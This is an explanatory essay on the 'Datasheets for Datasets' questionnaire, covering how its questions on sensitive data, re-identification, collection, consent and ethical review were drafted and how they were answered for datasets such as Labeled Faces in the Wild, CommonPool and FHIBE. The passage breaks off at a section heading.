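# Datasheets for Datasets: What They Ask About Sensitive Data, Collection, Consent and Permitted Use

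## What a datasheet is and how its questions were written

A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer a set list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what others may do with it. In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, film reviews or rows of survey answers, that engineers use to train or test a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the form in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They posted a first draft in March 2018 and published the final text in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021.

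The final list has 50 questions, not counting the "Any other comments?" at the end of each group. Nine of them apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading this condition broadly. Any text that people wrote meets it, so a dataset of film reviews qualifies, as does one of medical records.

### Makers, users and the people in the data

Adult, a dataset popular in research on algorithmic fairness, shows who the parties are. Each row describes a person who answered the US Current Population Survey in March 1994. Its makers extracted the rows from a census database, processed them and donated the result to a public archive, the UCI Machine Learning Repository. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning and found Adult in 118 of them.

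The survey respondents are the data subjects, the people the data is about. Whoever assembles a dataset is its creator. The researchers behind those 118 articles are downstream users, people who train, test or build on a dataset that others made (Gebru and colleagues call them "dataset consumers"). A downstream user can download the file without contacting the creator, and someone who answered the survey in 1994 has little reason to have heard of either.

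People make mistakes with datasets they did not create. Fabris and colleagues describe the case of German Credit, another dataset popular with fairness researchers. Many studies use it to compare the treatment of men and women, and papers from 2020 and 2021 still did so after a 2019 analysis had shown that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from it. Fabris and colleagues separate two causes of such errors: "opacity", where good documentation does not exist, and "sparsity", where it exists but does not reach the people who need it. A datasheet addresses opacity, but it would have helped less with German Credit, because the correction was already in print and researchers overlooked it.

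### The comparison with electronic components

The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Timnit Gebru, the paper's first author, was familiar with datasheets from her earlier work at Apple, where, according to her Stanford page, she designed circuits for products including the first iPad. In a 2022 interview with The Markup, *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, she explained that students learn about components as ideal tools that always work, but real components don't always work. An engineer therefore reads the datasheet before using a part in a system, and may learn that it suits a railway but not a life-support machine.

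Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2019) developed the analogy further in a revised text with the same title. Engineers can describe every capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, with one idealised mathematical model. Real capacitors deviate from that model in different ways, and which deviations cause harm depends on the circuit. They argue that just as a small flaw in one part can disrupt a whole system, a skew in a dataset can pass into every model trained on it.

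The comparison with electronic components has limits. Component makers work under International Electrotechnical Commission standards, which specify manufacturing conditions and tests, so a buyer reads measurements that another laboratory could repeat. Dataset creators had no equivalent. Datasets can also describe people, which components do not, and medicine was arguably the better model for questions about them. The 2019 text drew a second parallel, with clinical trials in the United States, where participants must be told that a drug is experimental and must consent, and where a review board and the Food and Drug Administration examine the design beforehand. Gebru and colleagues named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects individuals' data and privacy, as machine learning's nearest legal counterpart. They cut the medical parallel from the final text and kept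 a few lines on electronics.

### The seven groups of questions

The groups roughly follow the life of a dataset. The counts below leave out "Any other comments?".

| Group | What the creators set down | Questions | Questions only for data about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid | 3 | None |
| Composition | What the examples are, how many there are, and what is missing or wrong | 15 | Subpopulations; whether anyone could identify individuals; sensitive data |
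| Collection | How, when and through whom they acquired the data | 11 | Direct or third-party source; notice; consent; withdrawal; impact assessment |
| Preprocessing | How they cleaned or labelled the data, and whether they kept the raw version | 3 | None |
| Uses | What the dataset has served for, could serve for and should not serve for | 5 | None |
| Distribution | Who will receive the dataset, when, and under what licence | 6 | None |
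| Maintenance | Who hosts, corrects and updates the dataset | 7 | Limits on how long they may keep the data |

The count of nine leaves out questions that all dataset creators are asked, whatever their data, about confidential material such as medical communications, crowdworkers' pay, ethical review, and uses that could lead to unfair treatment.

Creators should read the composition and collection questions before they gather any data, and answer them once collection is over. They should answer the distribution and maintenance questions before they share the dataset with anyone. A team that reads the consent question early can still ask for consent, rather than having to report just before release that it didn't.

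### Two years of drafting

Gebru and colleagues spent about two years on the questions. They wrote an initial set from their own experience, then tested it by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets that other people had made. One was Labeled Faces in the Wild, which contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people that researchers took from online news stories. The other contained film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University had sorted into positive and negative. Through this test, Gebru and colleagues found gaps, redundancies and unclear wording in the questions.

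Gebru and colleagues picked these two datasets largely because their makers had documented them unusually well, which should have made the datasheets easier to complete. Even so, in the faces datasheet printed in 2019, the answers on ethical review, notice and impact assessment are all "Unknown". The answer on notice is also hard to reconcile with the one two questions later, on withdrawal of consent, which records that the people in the photographs were not explicitly informed. If experts on documentation could slip like this with a well-documented dataset, ordinary teams will too. The final text includes only the film-review example, where the stock answer has been expanded from "Unknown" to specify that the information is unknown to the datasheet's authors. The longer wording is better because it makes clear that the writers could not find the answer, while leaving open whether the dataset's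 creators had it.

The researchers next tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. They helped some of the teams write datasheets and observed where the questions failed. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers commented on the public draft, and a team of lawyers reviewed the questions.

After working with product teams, Gebru and colleagues reworded the questions to discourage yes/no answers and added the group of questions about uses. The 2018 draft covered unsuitable uses under motivation, and only "obvious" ones.

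The rewording only partly succeeded. Most questions still invite a yes or no, followed by "If so, please describe", so creators have to explain only a yes. Some other questions do require them to explain a no. For example, if their sample does not represent the larger population, they must say why. None of the nine questions reserved for data about people requires this, so a creator can write that nobody consented without explaining why.

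### Why the legal section disappeared

The 2018 draft ended with a group of ten questions headed "Legal & Ethical Considerations", which included nearly everything the draft asked about data subjects. Gebru and colleagues deleted the group because they observed that product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they met them at the relevant stage of the work. They don't report how many teams they observed or how much the answers improved.

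The reason for spreading the legal questions across the datasheet is still plausible. A separate legal page at the end looks like another department's job, whereas an engineer who has just described a web scraper can add in the same sitting whether anyone told the people whose data it collected. But a lawyer or data subject who could once have turned to one page must now look through several groups of questions.

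The draft included a direct question about whether the dataset complied with the GDPR and other standards, such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Act. On the lawyers' advice, the researchers replaced such questions with factual ones whose answers are relevant to compliance "without requiring dataset creators to make legal judgments".

Few engineers are competent to judge whether a dataset complies with the GDPR, which is a legal question. Their "yes" may be worthless, and creators who answer "no" admit noncompliance in writing. But the team knows whether it notified people and in what words. The drawback of asking about these facts instead is that nobody any longer states whether the dataset complies. A creator can fill in every field of a datasheet for an unlawful dataset, and a downstream user needs some legal knowledge to notice.

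Setting the 2018 wording beside the final text shows where each question went.

| Matter | 2018 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Did people know about the collection? | Did people receive notice, how, and in what exact words? (Collection) |
| Consent | Did people know the purpose, did they consent, and could they withdraw? | Did they consent, and in what exact words? Withdrawal is a separate question. (Collection) |
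| Harm | Could the dataset expose people to harm or legal action, and what did the creators do about it? | Has anyone analysed the impact on data subjects? (Collection) What should users know, and what could they do, to reduce harm? (Uses) |
| Unfairness | Does the dataset favour or disadvantage a social group, and how did the creators mitigate this? | What should users know to avoid unfair treatment? (Uses) |
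| Privacy guarantees | What guarantees did people receive, and what ensures them? | No direct successor; limits on retention come closest. (Maintenance) |
| Sensitive data | Does the dataset contain sensitive or confidential information? | Separate questions on confidential data, identification and sensitive data. (Composition) |
| Regulation | Does the dataset comply with the GDPR or other standards? | Removed |

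The final wording on notice and consent is stronger because creators must now provide the text that people saw, so readers can judge it. The three specific questions about sensitive data are also harder to evade than one general question.

In 2018, creators had to report what they had done to reduce harm, but the mitigation question in the final text concerns what a downstream user could do. Creators must still describe any impact assessment they commissioned and its outcomes, but they no longer have to say directly whether they did anything to reduce harm. The final text also omits the questions on privacy guarantees and on the community norms that govern data from human communications. The question on norms would have been a good one for anyone copying posts from a forum.

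### What the authors wanted, and what they ruled out

Gebru and colleagues mainly wanted datasheets to help creators reflect on what they are doing, including its risks, while they can still change it. They also wanted to give users the information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid accidentally misusing it. The paper lists policy makers, journalists, data subjects and people affected by the resulting models as other possible readers. A datasheet that outsiders write years later, like the two trial ones, can help users, but it comes too late to change how the data was collected.

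In the fill-in template that Microsoft distributes, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues state that the questions are not a checklist, and they invite creators to add, revise or remove questions to suit their circumstances. A drawback of this flexibility is that a creator can drop the consent questions and still call the result a datasheet.

Dataset creators are meant to write datasheets themselves rather than generate them with software. Automation is convenient, but it would defeat the aim of making creators think, and the final text keeps this warning. In the 2019 revision, Gebru and colleagues also said they did not intend datasheets to verify or prove a dataset's composition, or to show that the data measures what its makers think it does. The final text unfortunately omits that sentence, but the point still holds. If creators write that everyone consented, a reader has only their word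 and any wording or screenshots they attach.

The final text describes other limits. Dataset creators cannot foresee every use of a dataset. Finding bias often takes demographic labels that they lack, sometimes because privacy rules prevent them from getting those labels. The format suits constantly changing datasets poorly, and writing the answers always takes time. The paper's discussion of the time required is fairly hopeful, and it reports pilots inside Microsoft, Google and IBM. By May 2022, Gebru sounded much less hopeful. She told The Markup that a company will not do the work if it hears that it needs five people instead of one and three years instead of a month, and she concluded that only regulation would change the incentives.

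### Other templates

Many published datasets come with a similar document instead of a datasheet. One kind is the data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets. In it, creators describe the variety of language in the data and the demographics of its speakers. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding the questions from data statements to a datasheet when the data is text or speech.

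The dataset nutrition label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed, also in 2018, is mainly quantitative. It shows how each variable's values are distributed and how variables occur together. Fabris and colleagues treat it as a complement to the datasheet's written answers. The label's makers later adopted some of the datasheet questions.

Gebru and colleagues describe a data card as a lightweight version of a datasheet. Google researchers released one with Open Images, a large collection of labelled pictures. All of these documents are meant for people to read, unlike Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets.

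A shorter form is appealing when there are many datasets to document. Fabris and colleagues set out to document 226, and wrote full datasheets and nutrition labels for the three most popular, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They did not have the resources to do this for the whole collection, so they devised a compact format, the "data brief", to cover all 226.

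## What the questions on personal and sensitive data ask

Datasheets for Datasets puts its questions about what a dataset reveals about people near the end of the composition group. By then, the dataset's creators have recorded what each example contains and which errors they know of, and they need that record to answer the questions that follow. For example, they have to know that their files include birth dates before they can judge whether those dates identify anyone.

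### People and confidential material

In an earlier revision, "Does the dataset relate to people?" was a separate question. In the final text, Gebru and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to skip the remaining questions if the dataset does not relate to people. This saves a line, but when the later answers are missing, a reader can't tell whether the creators decided that the questions didn't apply or never considered them. Creators can prevent this ambiguity with little effort by answering the original question anyway.

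Creators can overlook the people in their datasets. Street photographs collected for recognising road signs will also show pedestrians and number plates, and film reviews discuss actors as well as films. To answer the questions on personal data properly, creators have to check everything in a sample of the raw files, including file names and the metadata that cameras attach to pictures.

The question on confidential material gives the examples of data protected by legal privilege or doctor–patient confidentiality, and people's non-public communications. Confidentiality depends on how and with whom someone shared the information, whereas sensitivity depends on what the information is about. For example, a conviction in an open court record is sensitive but not confidential, while an email about next year's product is confidential though it reveals nothing sensitive about its author.

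To answer this question, creators have to look beyond the data itself and find out where it came from, whether the source restricted access, and whether a contract or professional duty covered it. A full answer names that duty, explains what permits the release, and lists what the creators removed.

### Subpopulations

If a dataset sorts people into groups, such as by age or gender, its creators should describe how they identified the groups and how the data divides among them. Users can then judge whether the dataset suits their task, which depends largely on where the labels came from. A column called "gender" may contain people's own statements, clerks' entries on forms or strangers' guesses from photographs, and nobody can tell which without documentation.

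Gebru and colleagues gave a good answer of this kind in their trial datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. The dataset's makers had not recorded demographic groups. For a later study, three paid workers per image on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each person's age, gender and race. According to the resulting figures, 77.5% of the people were male, 83.5% were White and only 1.57% were 20 or younger, which makes the dataset unsuitable for testing face recognition on children.

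Labels that let users check for bias are often sensitive data themselves. A creator who adds race labels to answer a datasheet question more fully makes the dataset riskier for the people in it, and must then declare those labels as sensitive.

### Identifying people directly and indirectly

A name, a face or an email address can identify someone directly. Indirect identification means combining the dataset with other information until only one person fits. This risk is easy to underestimate because each field looks harmless by itself.

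Suppose a hospital releases the records of 1,200 patients from a hypothetical town with 48,000 adults, so that one adult in 40 is in the dataset. The hospital has deleted the names but kept each patient's sex, year of birth, postcode area and diagnosis. Half the town's adults are women, the adults' birth years are spread evenly over 60 years, and the town has 20 postcode areas of equal size.

Anna's neighbour knows that she is one of the patients, roughly how old she is, and where she lives. The town has 24,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 20 = 20 women with Anna's birth year and postcode area, including Anna. Each of the other 19 has a 1 in 40 chance of being in the dataset, so the chance that none of them is in it is (39/40)^19, or about 62%. In that case, only one record fits, and the neighbour can read off Anna's diagnosis.

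| Fields in the record | Women in the town who fit Anna's description | Chance that Anna's is the only matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and birth year | 400 | Almost zero |
| Sex, five-year age band and postcode area | 100 | 8% |
| Sex, birth year and postcode area | 20 | 62% |
| Sex, birth year and month, and postcode area | 2 or 3 | 96% |

Someone who doesn't know whether Anna was a patient would find it harder to identify her record. With a register of the town's residents, they could narrow the possible matches to 20 women, or to two or three if the hospital had kept the birth month. The risk depends on both the data and what outsiders already know, but creators can measure only the data. They can count how many records have a unique combination of values. They can also replace exact birth years with bands, which in this example cuts the neighbour's chance from 62% to 8%.

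A full answer lists the fields that an outsider might know, gives the number of unique combinations of their values, and names the registers or websites that someone could match them with. An answer that says only "no, we removed all names" shows that the creators considered only direct identification.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that data counts as anonymous under the GDPR only if individuals can no longer be identified by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. They add that blurring a face achieves little if the caption still names the person.

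### Sensitive data and the GDPR's special categories

The last of these questions covers data that "might be considered sensitive in any way" and lists examples. Much of the list matches the "special categories" of personal data in Article 9 of the GDPR.

| Kind of data | Datasheet's examples | GDPR Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Political opinions, union membership | Yes | Yes |
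| Beliefs | Religious | Religious and philosophical |
| Sexuality | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation and sex life |
| Health data, genetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric data | Yes, whatever its use | Only when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely |
| Location | Yes | No |
| Financial data | Yes | No |
| Government identification, such as social security numbers | Yes | No |
| Criminal history | Yes | No; Article 10 covers it separately |

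The datasheet's additions are sensible because a stolen card number or a home address can do more immediate damage than a record of someone's philosophical beliefs. The datasheet's list is also open-ended, unlike Article 9's. But the GDPR has much heavier legal consequences, since it generally prohibits processing the special categories unless a condition such as explicit consent applies, whereas a dataset creator filling in a datasheet only has to describe the sensitive data.

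Neither list mentions children. Hong and colleagues include children's data under Article 9 in one passage, but later correctly note that the GDPR protects children through other provisions. Oregon's privacy law does treat all personal data of a known child under 13 as sensitive. A creator who works through the datasheet's examples could miss a folder of school photographs, even though the question's phrase "in any way" plainly covers it.

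The question also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact without stating it. A location history with weekly visits to a dialysis clinic is in practice health data, and a CV may reveal its owner's religion through volunteer work. Searching for column names such as "religion" would miss both. For each kind of sensitive data, a full answer explains whether the dataset records it outright or lets someone infer it, roughly how many people it concerns, and whether a user could connect it to a named person.

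### The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild

Researchers, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released Labeled Faces in the Wild in October 2007 with money from the US National Science Foundation. The dataset is used to test whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. The researchers ran a face detector over news pictures, discarded false detections and faces they couldn't name, took each name from the caption, and cropped the pictures to 250 by 250 pixels.

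In their trial datasheet, Gebru and colleagues answered the questions about the people in the photographs as follows.

| Matter | Answer |
|---|---|
| Relates to people | Yes, it contains people's faces |
| Confidential | No, because everything came from public news sources |
| Offensive or upsetting | No, only faces and names |
| Identifies individuals | Each image carries the person's name |
| Sensitive | Not confidential, because the information came from news stories |
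| Source | Public websites, not the people themselves |
| Ethical review, notice, impact assessment | Unknown |
| Consent | No, but the images and captions were already public |
| Withdrawal of consent | No; nobody explicitly informed the people |
| Risk of harm in future uses | Minimal, because the data was already public |
| Unsuitable uses | High-stakes tasks, such as law enforcement |
| Limits on retention | None |

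The answers on technical matters are more thorough. Gebru and colleagues explain how to divide the pictures for training and testing, and how to calculate the standard error of the results. They note that wrong captions could have produced wrong names, that the makers kept the raw images, and that the dataset is self-contained. A mailing list announces changes, and the university hosts the files, including older versions. The dataset has no licence, and copyright in the pictures stays with the newspapers. The main text gives the number of people as 5,749, but a summary table gives 5,649. The first figure is right, since 1,680 people have several pictures and 4,069 have one.

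They end with a list of weaknesses. The face detector may make systematic errors by race, gender or age, and it found few faces in profile. The newspapers may also have covered some places and groups more than others.

### Is "already public" an answer?

The answers on sensitivity, consent and harm all rest on the fact that the pictures had appeared in the news. The film-review datasheet, the only one printed in the final paper, contained similar reasoning in the same revision: the raw files include names and email addresses, "but these are already public on the internet newsgroup".

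The argument has some merit, but it is a poor fit for the three questions. News sites had published these pictures to a wide audience, and one more copy changes little for a head of state. The makers would also have struggled to contact 5,749 people.

Gebru and colleagues had to report whether the data reveals things like racial origin or contains biometric data. They replied that none of it was confidential, which is a different question. The answer should have been yes, because publishing a photograph doesn't change what it shows. Crowd workers had judged people's race from these pictures, and the same datasheet prints the percentages.

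The datasheet's answer on consent at least begins with a plain "No". The explanation after it adds little, because people in news photographs usually didn't publish them and may never have agreed to be photographed. The GDPR has an exception for special-category data that individuals have "manifestly made public", but Hong and colleagues point out that it covers only what people disclosed themselves. A newspaper's picture of someone would not qualify.

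The reasoning is weakest on harm. Because the photographs had already been published, the dataset does not expose secret ones, but exposure is only one possible harm. Newspaper readers saw a face beside a story, while the dataset gives its users thousands of cropped faces with names attached, which they can use to develop face recognition software. In the next answer, Gebru and colleagues warn against using the dataset for law enforcement, a warning that would be unnecessary if earlier publication had removed the risk.

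Hong and colleagues review legal scholarship that develops this objection more generally. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. On this view, someone who posts for a forum's members can reasonably object when a company copies the whole forum. Woodrow Hartzog calls the belief that public data is harmless the "public information fallacy". Other scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have while facts about them are scattered and hard to find, which they lose when someone gathers those facts in one place. Clearview AI gathered photographs from social media into a face recognition database, and regulators imposed multimillion-dollar fines on the company.

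"Public" can also describe confidential material that should never have been online. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images from the web. One of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset contained only links.

These objections are weaker for a president's portrait than for a picture of a private person whom a newspaper photographed once. Still, "already public" belongs in the answer about where the data came from. A better answer on sensitivity, which would have taken no extra research, would have been "Yes, every picture links a face to a name, and most suggest the person's race. All of them came from published news stories."

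### Scraped data that nobody has read

One person could look through 13,233 photographs in a week, but viewing the 12.8 billion images in CommonPool at one per second, without stopping, would take about 400 years.

CommonPool is a dataset of images and captions that Gadre and colleagues released in 2023 for research on how to select training data. They took the web addresses of the images from 2014 to 2022 snapshots of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. They distribute a table of these addresses and captions, and a program that downloads the images and blurs the faces it detects. By 2025, users had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than two million times.

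*DataComp* (2023) includes a complete datasheet, but its answers about people are candid but vague. The creators write that people "may appear" in the data. They also say it is "possible" that some material is confidential, for example because someone put private files online maliciously or without realising what they were. They did not label any subpopulations, though users could extract some from the captions. They "conjecture" that users may still be able to identify individuals, because the face detector could fail and captions probably contain names. They answer yes to the question about sensitive data, which they call "highly likely" at this scale, and list face blurring and filters for sexual and toxic content as precautions.

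CommonPool's answers are better than those in the faces datasheet because they make clear that the data isn't harmless. But they would be true of almost any scraped dataset of this size, and a downstream user can't tell from them even roughly how many passports CommonPool contains. The questions are written for creators who know what they have collected, whereas its creators could only guess from how they collected it.

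Sampling is the obvious remedy, as long as the sample is large enough to catch rare items. If a team checks *n* random examples and finds no passports, it can be 95% confident only that their true share is below about 3/*n*. For a sample of 10,000 from a dataset of 12.8 billion images, that limit is about 3.8 million passports (3/10,000 × 12.8 billion). Readers therefore learn little from "We checked and found none" unless the creators also give the sample size.

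### What an audit of CommonPool found

Hong and colleagues used a far larger sample, the smallest official version of CommonPool, which they downloaded in April 2025. It contains 12.8 million examples chosen at random, or 0.1% of the whole. They extracted the text visible in the images, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool for detecting personal information, over that text and the captions. Presidio flagged far too much, including 3.3 million names in the image text alone, and it mistook random strings of digits for account numbers. So they used it and keyword searches only to find candidates, and counted an example only after a person had looked at it.

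For faces, they ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The researchers looked at all of these and judged that 854 showed real human faces, 357 showed drawings and 234 were false alarms. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 109 million images with real faces that CommonPool's detector missed.

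| What they looked for | Confirmed in the sample | Estimate for all of CommonPool (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Images with human faces that the standard download leaves unblurred | 854 of 100,000 | 100–119 million |
| Résumés and cover letters of people with a public online presence | 168 of 12.8 million | 136,000–200,000 |
| Images from websites in US certification schemes for children's privacy | 315 of 12.8 million | 272,000–358,000 |
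| Full names together with religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation | 142 of 12.8 million | No estimate |

A keyword search produced 3,770 candidate résumés, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The researchers then searched for each person online and kept the 168 résumés that matched a public profile or news item on at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year. Most of the 168 gave contact details. Some disclosed disability, religion or a criminal record, and a few contained facts about other people, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children.

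They also found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers, but gave no totals for these. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Of 5,000 images with location tags in their camera metadata, 28.6% had exact coordinates, and about 6% of those also included someone's full name.

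These estimates are probably too low, because the text searches covered mainly English and the résumé count left out anyone without a public profile. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, though, so many would be hard to recognise. Some of the job seekers had posted their résumés themselves, but that doesn't show that they wanted them copied. One social security number came from a document that a person had apparently posted on social media, but CommonPool linked to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the copy.

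Before release, the dataset's creators tested their face detector and found that it missed about one face in ten (a recall of 90.5%). They wrote in the datasheet that they had found "strong performance" and referred readers to an appendix for the test. Users would have had a much better idea of the risk if the answer on identification had included the figure. The blurring is also optional, and the released file includes the position of every detected face, so a user can extract the faces instead of blurring them.

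The creators also stated that they respect robots.txt, the file in which website owners list what automated programs may copy. Common Crawl followed those files when it made its archive, but Hong and colleagues found that the program for downloading the images ignored them and followed only tags on individual images. About a fifth of the links no longer worked in April 2025, and 19% of those failures were refusals of permission.

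A research team can't be expected to inspect every image, but it could check 1,445 by hand in a few days. For scraped data, a useful answer on sensitivity would describe the sample and how it was checked, and give an estimate with its margin of error. The datasheet question requires none of this, and an answer of "highly likely" satisfies its instruction to "please provide a description".

### Extra questions for speech and health data

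The general questions also leave gaps for specialised data. In sound recordings, for example, deleting a name from the transcript does not delete it from the audio. Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, drew up additional questions after reviewing 178 studies and 220 speech datasets. One is whether the creators removed personal information from the transcript, the audio or both. They recommend removing it from both, but report that creators often redact only the transcript. Existing techniques for disguising voices have limited success or noticeably degrade the speech.

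Another of their questions is about metadata, the facts stored alongside each recording. Datasets for dementia research may include each speaker's score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and reasoning. Others include when a speech impairment began or what surgery the speaker had. The creators must state whether speakers agreed to have this information disclosed, separately from whether they agreed to be recorded.

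They also expand the question on subpopulations to cover accents, dialects and speech impairments. Creators should define these groups, because linguists disagree about the terms, and should preferably let speakers describe themselves. A stutter is health information and an accent can suggest ethnic origin, so a good description of the groups in speech data will often itself be sensitive data.

Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted the datasheet for medical data in *Healthsheet*, after interviewing 21 experts and trying the questions on three public datasets. One interviewee said they had to go back to data providers to ask whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the patient's own identification. *Healthsheet* requires creators who record demographic groups to explain why, who assigned the categories, whether patients know and consent, and whether a patient can have an entry corrected.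 Creators who record none must say whether a regulation prevented them, and what they do instead to reduce differences in error rates between groups. This improves on the general datasheet, where a creator can answer "no" without explanation.

Other questions help show who is missing from the data. Creators must give the criteria for joining a study, the languages it used, and what they did to make it accessible. Two of the three trial datasets were about multiple sclerosis, which can cause tremors and poor eyesight. A study run through a smartphone app may lose the patients with the worst symptoms, and a table of age and gender would not show this.

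Rostamzadeh and colleagues want creators to protect confidentiality by removing identifying details according to the rules of the country concerned, but following those rules may not prevent identification. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA does not limit how anyone uses data once it counts as de-identified. Yet medical records contain many details of the kind that identified Anna. A patient may have several hospital stays, and the dates of each stay reduce the number of people the record could describe.

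*Healthsheet* requires creators to state whether a new release of a dataset contains more data on patients from an earlier one. If it does, someone may be able to link the two releases and learn more about a patient than either contains. So with each such release, the creators need to check again whether patients can be identified, rather than rely on the first release's datasheet.

Both sets of extra questions come mainly from people who make, study and use datasets. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues drew on published literature and their own professional experience, and did not recruit speakers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed clinicians, engineers and specialists in law and ethics, and acknowledge that involving patients could greatly improve the questionnaire.

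## How collection and consent are recorded

After describing what a dataset reveals about people, its creators explain how they got the data and whether those people knew.

### Acquisition, workers and pay

Gebru and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data: what creators observe directly, such as film ratings; what people report about themselves; and what someone infers, such as a model's guess at a person's age. They ask creators to explain how they checked any reported or inferred data. Inferred labels deserve the most suspicion, because the people they describe have usually never seen them.

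Many datasets mix all three. FHIBE, for example, is a collection of photographs that Sony AI published in 2025 to test whether image software works equally well for different groups of people. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, record that the camera settings came from the image files, the people in the photographs reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and annotators outlined faces and bodies. They accepted age and pronouns as reported because nobody could verify them.

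Creators must also give the period of collection and say whether the data was created during that period. Sony AI began collecting in April 2023 but accepted older photographs, some from 2011, so a participant could be agreeing to the use of a picture taken twelve years earlier.

Hutiri and Hoag state that everyone was paid at least the local minimum wage. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, report that the people in the photographs earned a median of 12 times the minimum wage. This figure is more useful because readers need to know the amount to assess consent. Very low pay suggests exploitation, while high pay can tempt people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, or to lie to take part.

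Creators then state whether they collected the data from people directly or through someone else. Hutiri and Hoag answer "directly", but they also disclose that commercial vendors recruited the participants and could subcontract the work with Sony's permission. A reader needs that detail to work out who explained the project to participants. When the data comes from an existing collection, the key question is what people told its first collector. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) summarises research guidelines with three good questions for this case: whether the dataset is explicitly open for research, whether the original consent covers the new use, and whether the people in it could conceivably object.

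### Why review boards pass over public data

In the United States, an institutional review board examines research on people before it starts, under a federal policy called the Common Rule. Whether a board has to examine a dataset depends on how terms such as "human subject" are defined. The text reproduced by Marshall University defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses identifiable private information. Someone who copies public web pages doesn't interact with anyone, and a board can reason that a public page isn't private.

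If the board decides that the work does involve human subjects, the work may still be exempt, because the regulation, which Fresno State also reprints, exempts secondary research on publicly available identifiable information. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) explains that boards generally either exempt research on public data or decide that it doesn't involve human subjects. An exempt study is still subject to the Common Rule's ethical principles but not its legal requirements, while a study without human subjects isn't covered by the rule.

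Neither test measures what could happen to the people in the data, so a researcher may be able to copy someone's passport from a public website without review. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* summarises Metcalf and Crawford's argument that data science is often research about humans without legally counting as human-subjects research, and that the exemption for public data relies on an outdated assumption.

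Researchers who questioned staff at 59 US review boards also found no consensus on which studies of online social data need review, and the staff said they lacked technical expertise. Of 727 studies of the discussion site Reddit, only 13.9% mentioned ethical review, mostly to record an exemption.

Readers can learn little about risk from a datasheet answer of "no review needed". *DataComp-LM* (2024), which presents a large collection of web text for training language models, reports that its creators held no formal review because the data was already public. That is the creators' own judgement, and it doesn't show what a review board would have decided. A datasheet would be more useful if it named the board and reported whether the board found the work exempt or outside its remit, and why.

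Sony AI obtained ethics approval from an outside board, WCG, before collecting anything. Hutiri and Hoag describe the risk as minimal because taking a photograph is unlikely to harm anyone more than daily life does. This is true, but it leaves out the main danger to participants, which comes from publishing the photograph. Hutiri and Hoag cover that danger in their answer on impact assessment.

### What a bare "yes" hides

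Notice means telling people about the data collection, and consent means they agree to it. *Large image datasets* (2020) traces informed consent to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi medical experiments, and to the Helsinki declaration of 1964. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) explains that in medical ethics, valid consent requires a person who is capable of deciding, has enough information and chooses freely. Under the GDPR, consent must also be specific, unambiguous and given for each purpose, and people can withdraw it at any time.

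Gebru and colleagues ask for the exact words of both the notice and the consent form. Suppose one form reads "I agree that this university may use my recording for research until 2028", and another reads "I agree that the university may share my recording with others, who may use it to develop AI products". The creators of both datasets could truthfully answer "yes, everyone consented", but only the second form would allow a company to train a product on the recordings. The first allows only the university to use them, and only until 2028, which a downstream user could not tell from the "yes".

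A short answer can also make it unclear who consented. The datasheet in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), a comparison of image generators, confirms in one line that crowd workers consented to take part in the human evaluation. The consent form appears elsewhere in the paper, and a pointer to it would have made this a good answer.

The conditions of consent can be lost when images are reused. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) describes three older face datasets, JAFFE, CK and FERET, whose subjects consented on the basis of terms of use that prohibited redistribution. According to the paper, the makers of an exhibition about AI training images showed these pictures without regard to those terms. Someone who knew only that the subjects had consented could have made the same mistake.

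### A record in detail: student presentations in Madrid

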